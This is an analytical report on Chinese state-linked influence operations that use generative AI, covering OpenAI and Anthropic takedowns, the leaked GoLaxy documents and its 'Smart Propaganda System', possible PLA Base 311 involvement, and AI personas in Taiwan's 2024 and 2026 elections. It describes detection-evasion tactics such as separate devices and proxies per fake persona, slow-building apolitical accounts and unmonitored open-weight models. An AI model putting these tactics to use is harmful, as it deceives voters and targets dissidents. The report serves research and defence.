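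The Takaichi campaign did worse. OpenAI found that its YouTube videos had at most four views and its tweets typically had no engagement. Its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

"Sneer Review" is the exception. Two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes in total, and a typical tweet from its main account got around 10,000 views. OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 3 only by assuming that this engagement was real, which is doubtful given who wrote the comments.

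A Russian case in the February 2026 report suggests that a post's reach depends largely on the size of the account's audience. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers but at least 2,600 times as many views, so audience size may not explain all of the gap. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and their wording differed, but the same model wrote them all at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the AI.

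RAND researchers suggested that fake accounts "may be the new limiting factor". The companies' findings support this, except that Chinese operators had thousands of accounts and were short only of ones that anyone followed. The main "VAGue Focus" account had 17,000 followers, but it had a different name in 2014 and then posted nothing for nearly a decade, so somebody had probably taken it over. In 2026 Graphika flagged an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a Philippine culture blog and had begun posting pro-China material. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it.

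The most far-reaching operation that OpenAI has reported, a Russian one it exposed in October 2026, also relied on real people. It was the first that the company had placed in Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators ran a sham think tank in Latin America whose employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior.

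Detection has not become as hard as the forecast suggested. By the user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 accounts from the Takaichi campaign in its first few days. X suspended a group of accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" without help from OpenAI. Language models remove one old clue, identical wording, but the "Nine—emdash Line" accounts were still recognizable by their stock photographs, default usernames and images from earlier campaigns. However, part of that network kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, until the Philippine news site Philstar found it independently. Outsiders also don't know how many accounts the Takaichi campaign started with, so the 200 removed could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

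Darren Linvill, who tracks Spamouflage at Clemson University, told Tang that there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He thought the network was better at suppressing speech, because it harasses members of the Chinese diaspora. This fits the claims in the police documents that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo. Campaigns like these can harm their targets without persuading anyone else, so view counts are a poor measure of their effect.

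### The operators nobody caught

These findings may describe only incompetent operators, because an AI company sees only the people who use its own models, and only those it catches. A careful Chinese unit would run Qwen on its own servers and never appear in an OpenAI report. The user in the Takaichi case carelessly had an American chatbot edit secret police documents, and OpenAI might otherwise never have connected the posts to the police. OpenAI called its findings on people linked to the Chinese government a "limited snapshot".

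The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic described its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse, so they probably make operators look more capable than they usually are. OpenAI had a stake in its June 2026 findings because it depends on new data centres and was the target of one of the campaigns. But it gave the activity the lowest possible rating, so it does not seem to have exaggerated.

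The objection is strong on how much AI Chinese operators use, because companies' case counts cannot settle that. A rise in cases may only mean that more investigators are looking. No one can rule out an undetected network of convincing fake Americans, either. Operators elsewhere have shown that parts of this are possible. Anthropic found that people linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations in his name. As far as the company knew, his contacts never realised. The Iranian state's agent-run accounts, posing as ordinary residents of American cities, had gathered nearly 80,000 followers by the middle of 2026. The limits of the technology therefore don't fully explain China's poor results.

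The objection is weaker on reach. The 50,000-post tally came from the unit itself, so it did not depend on which model wrote the posts or on what OpenAI could see. Linvill, a university researcher who could follow the network without an AI company's logs, told Tang that Spamouflage was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". Even a large audience would not show whether the posts changed opinions. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on opinion as an open question.

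## Has the Chinese military itself been caught, and what happened in Taiwan?

By early December 2026 nobody had publicly tied a PLA unit to a particular campaign of fake accounts that used generative AI. The operators whose affiliations investigators could identify worked for other parts of the party-state. Those in the Spamouflage and Takaichi cases had ties to law enforcement, and those in "Data Center Bandwagon" worked for a private firm with provincial clients. In most of the remaining cases OpenAI could not name an institution.

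Those unnamed operators could include soldiers, and the police may turn up so often because they are careless, not because they carry out most of the operations. Any case against the PLA has to use other evidence, such as leaked files, contracts and research papers.

### A company with Base 311 on its client list

The best lead came from leaked internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing data company. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of them, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. (He is not the Goldstein of the 2023 study on language models and propaganda.) The apparent leaker was an employee angry about pay and conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Vanderbilt later released the archive, and Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*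 presents it as a picture of one company's AI-driven influence system.

GoLaxy grew out of a computing institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of the leak by Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group. According to that analysis, page 379 lists GoLaxy's active clients, including China's internet regulator, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office, the science and technology arm of the Central Military Commission, and PLA Unit 61716 (Base 311).

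So Base 311, the PLA's own influence unit, was probably a customer of GoLaxy, a company that was building roughly what Li Bicheng had proposed. The list doesn't show what Base 311 bought, and GoLaxy also sells software that only monitors public opinion. The sale may also have preceded ChatGPT, since most of the documents are undated and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

The product that would fit the RAND forecast is GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. It has four parts:

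1. Follow political events and the mood on social media.
2. Identify the people worth targeting.
3. Write material for specific audiences, in several styles.
4. Publish, comment and repost through hundreds of humanlike accounts, which staff coordinate from a central dashboard.

GoLaxy's staff admitted that accounts were the bottleneck. Their remedy was to give each persona its own device, with a foreign phone number and a proxy internet address. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the Chinese firms that sell opinion monitoring and manipulation, Ohlberg (2026) points out that such precautions make accounts harder to detect but harder to multiply. She adds that the company struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. This supports the guess in the RAND paper that accounts might become the limiting factor, and it undercuts the paper's claim that costs stay flat as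 a network grows, since every new persona needs another device.

Researchers disagree about whether GoPro ever ran as advertised. In their essay for The New York Times, Goldstein and his Vanderbilt colleague Brett Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated". Vanderbilt University's announcement, *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), is a little more careful and describes GoLaxy as "apparently" deploying campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company had used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Ohlberg judges that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing in 2026 and that most systems on the market depended on human operators.

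Ohlberg's reading fits the details better. In its Hong Kong work, GoLaxy sifted 180,000 Twitter accounts for about 3,000 key people during the fight over the 2020 security law, before any chatbot could have written the posts. During the pandemic, the company spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy through fake Facebook accounts, much as a Russian troll farm would, with no obvious result. Doublethink Lab could confidently tie only four social media accounts to the company, and part of the evidence was that GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

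GoLaxy denied building a "bot network" or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, and called itself a purely independent business. The denial is hard to accept in full. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website, and former American officials said that US spy agencies had information confirming its work for Chinese intelligence and internal security agencies. Those officials were not talking about Base 311, so the evidence for the military connection is still the client list.

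### Fainter traces of the military

Chinese local governments publish many of their purchasing records, but Ohlberg notes that military and intelligence units typically do not disclose the details of theirs. The available evidence therefore comes mostly from what suppliers say about themselves. TRS, a listed Beijing company, names the Ministry of State Security and several defence-related units among its customers. This shows that they bought something from TRS, but outsiders do not know whether they bought its system for managing online commentators. Eefung, a firm in Hunan, shares a data-processing research centre with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. This shows interest and perhaps some capability.

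A recording that surfaced in October 2025 would be stronger evidence if it is genuine. In it, the head of a research institute in the PLA's Strategic Support Force allegedly discusses Taiwan's 2018 mayoral election in Kaohsiung with the manager of a data company. The implied budget for that election and the 2020 presidential race was 20 million yuan, about $3 million, according to Taipei Times (2025), citing Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun. The manager allegedly says that the firm's Taiwanese Facebook accounts have grown from 5.8 million to 60 million. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so he was either exaggerating or counting something other than usable accounts. The recording is unverified, and the planned operation it points to dates from years before generative AI was good enough to help.

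PLA research since the RAND warning shows interest more clearly than anything else. In *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024) found that students at the Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University had written many theses involving translation, mainly of material on the United States, Russia and South Korea. A good number were explicitly meant to support machine translation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith thought the force might be building bodies of text for AI-driven cognitive operations. That would address the shortage of linguists, but the same texts would also help intelligence analysts who only want to read foreign documents.

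The US Defense Department's annual reports on the Chinese military have described cognitive domain operations as psychological warfare combined with cyber operations. This too is evidence of the PLA's interest. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation with an annex on Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, and the PLA Cyberspace Force. The investigation was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, and the chairmen were alarmed by the ability of Zhipu's newest model to break into computer systems. A link between Zhipu and the force would have little bearing on the PLA's capability, because anyone can download the model. It also would not show that anyone had used the model to run fake Facebook accounts.

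In April 2024, the Cyberspace Force, the Aerospace Force and the Information Support Force replaced the Strategic Support Force, Base 311's parent. The Cyberspace Force inherited the cyber mission and seems the most likely to have taken over Base 311. The RAND researchers relied on authors' affiliations, which the reorganisation makes harder to interpret.

### Slow, or well hidden?

One explanation for the missing operation is that the PLA hides better than the police do. If it used open-weight models, AI companies would not see its prompts, and the House investigators stress that a model is hard to trace once someone has adapted and renamed it. Using contractors would also make attribution harder, because a platform that traced a fake account to GoLaxy would still not know which client had paid for it. Hardly anyone had managed to attribute an influence operation to the PLA before generative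 AI either.

The other explanation is that the PLA has been slow, or prefers to spend its money elsewhere. Li wrote in 2023 that China still relied on people for this work. GoLaxy, with nearly 1,000 employees and the backing of a national research institute, had difficulty keeping fake personas active on Facebook, and there is no obvious reason officers in Fuzhou would find it easier. China also broke up the force that would have run the programme, midway through the period in which that force was forecast to be adopting the technology.

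The client list and the research make it unlikely that the PLA has no interest at all. Otherwise, the evidence fits both explanations about equally well. A mixed explanation may be closest, in which the PLA buys monitoring and planning tools, experiments with the rest, and leaves most of the posting to others.

A continued lack of evidence would not help to choose between them, but a contract would if it showed Base 311 paying for software that runs accounts and not just software that watches them. So would internal status reports like the ones the police user pasted into ChatGPT, with dates, staff numbers and results, or technical data that tied long-lived personas to a military network. The best evidence that the PLA has been slow to adopt generative AI would be a current PLA operation in which people were found to be writing everything by hand.

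### The presidential election of January 2024

Taiwan is the fairest place to test the forecast because it is Base 311's traditional target and Beauchamp-Mustafaga had named its 2024 presidential election as the logical next target.

He was right that Chinese operators would use AI in Taiwan. In April 2024 Microsoft reported that this was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI-made material to try to influence a foreign election. On polling day Spamouflage posted an audio clip, probably AI-generated, in which Terry Gou, the Foxconn founder who had dropped out of the race, appeared to endorse another candidate. YouTube took it down before it reached many people. *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* in The Strategist reports that the network also used AI avatars as presenters, alongside faked paternity tests and supposedly leaked documents. The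 network's most common story was that Lai Ching-te, the eventual winner and candidate of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), had secretly agreed to buy $65 billion of American arms in return for help with winning.

Under the RAND paper's definitions, cloned voices and synthetic presenters belong to the second generation of manipulation. The content had changed, but it still came from Spamouflage accounts.

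As far as the documents show, GoLaxy worked at an earlier stage of the process. In one week at the end of November 2023 it tracked 634,448 pieces of online content about the election, according to Taipei Times (2026), and in December it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. Using software to find out what people are arguing about is only the first capability on Li's list. Experts still disagree about whether the wider Chinese effort achieved anything. The DPP kept the presidency but was weakened, which many domestic factors could explain.

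### The local elections of November 2026

Taiwan voted again on 28 November 2026, this time for mayors and county chiefs. In October its main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, told legislators that China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information in the first nine months of the year. That was up about 48% from 1.69 million a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The Bureau also said that China had expanded its use of AI to gather information on candidates and polls and to manipulate voters.

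The Bureau's count cannot show that AI caused the rise, because it includes both slogans pasted by hand and AI-generated videos. The total would also rise if the Bureau searched harder or if operators copied more text, the old method that AI was supposed to replace. Nor does the count measure effect, since a post that nobody read counts as much as one that a million people shared. The RAND paper predicted a dramatic rise in astroturfing, and the direction matches, but attributing the rise to AI would require knowing how many of the items were machine-made in each year.

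Taiwan reported many accounts to Meta, but they seem to have had little influence. Officials flagged nearly 2,700 on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Someone had apparently created them in batches, with similar Chinese names and different numbers. Of the 2,400 that one government report analysed, 74% gave their location as China, which would make it harder for them to pass as Taiwanese voters. Meta removed the accounts and said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers.

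One Taiwanese official described a more patient approach, in which accounts chatted about fortune-telling like ordinary Taiwanese, then one day attacked the government and said they were too disappointed to vote. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement. The official may have meant other accounts, or Meta may define "election-related" more narrowly.

Independent researchers from Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab examined activity in October and November, using software that looks for differences in wording and tone between people and machines. They found accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities before introducing messages in favour of unification, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. Some spent months publishing provocative AI-generated images on Instagram,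 then turned to politics on Threads as the vote approached. Others posed as DPP supporters while interacting with pro-China accounts and amplifying their messages.

These accounts are closer to the imaginary friend in the RAND paper than anything OpenAI found, and they follow the 2018 advice from two employees of Base 311's front company almost step by step. This resemblance suggests PLA involvement but doesn't establish it, because others use the same trick. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told Chew (2026, *Tackling doubt and distrust*) that his team had seen a similar turn to politics just before the 2022 and 2024 elections. Barnes (2026), in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, the Portuguese edition of a New York Times story, says only that groups aligned with the Chinese government are believed to control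 the 2026 accounts.

The personas were also less automated than the forecast implied. The researchers called some of them "cyberborgs" because people wrote the text and used AI for the pictures. Some posted on an office-hours schedule. The team found no evidence of the hyper-targeted messages that GoLaxy had been exploring. Another network, which Meta took down earlier in the year, seems to have been run by hand. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, reports that its operators used Taiwanese proxy addresses and still spent $15,000 on advertising.

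The reach of the 2026 material is harder to dismiss than that of the campaigns in OpenAI's reports. Taiwanese officials told Meta about some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most attacking DPP politicians and policies. One set accused Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, of bullying other pupils, which he denies. The videos drew 2.35 million interactions, or nearly 1,100 each on average. A few popular videos may account for most of that, though, and some interactions may have come from other fake accounts.

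Then, on 4 December, Doublethink Lab published an assessment of suspected China-linked accounts on Threads, most of them critical of the DPP. Posts from 100 of these accounts had more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). Even if those 100 were the most successful, their average of more than 250,000 views per account is far above the handful of views that the anti-Takaichi videos got. The operators, if they were linked to China, can evidently get Taiwanese people to look at their posts. The view counts are not evidence that AI helped them or that anyone voted differently.

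Some of the false material came from Taiwanese people. By mid-November the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. The deputy head of the police agency told reporters that it was hard to determine whether the disinformation came from China, because the people behind it hid their locations.

### Models that write like Taiwanese people

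Marcellino and colleagues had proposed watching for Chinese language models trained on Taiwanese text, an early warning sign that avoids some of these problems. The closest publicly known match is GoLaxy's Taiwan collection, which links profiles of politicians and parties to more than 6.2 million news articles and social media posts. The company also had a project for at least 100 virtual characters who would speak Mandarin, English and Hoklo, the Taiwanese form of Southern Min. Taipei Times reports that GoLaxy created the characters, but The Online Citizen describes only a plan. The collection could be used to train a model, but neither this database nor the set of scripted characters is itself a language model.

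Operators may no longer need a special model to sound Taiwanese, though in 2023 it was reasonable to expect that China would have to build one. In early 2026 Wang's team found a stray line from an AI prompt in the editing history of a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that publishes articles in bulk. It was an instruction to rewrite the article in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience, in no more than 500 words. Someone had deleted it within two minutes. By 2026 an operator could prompt a general model this way, which leaves much less for an outside analyst to find.
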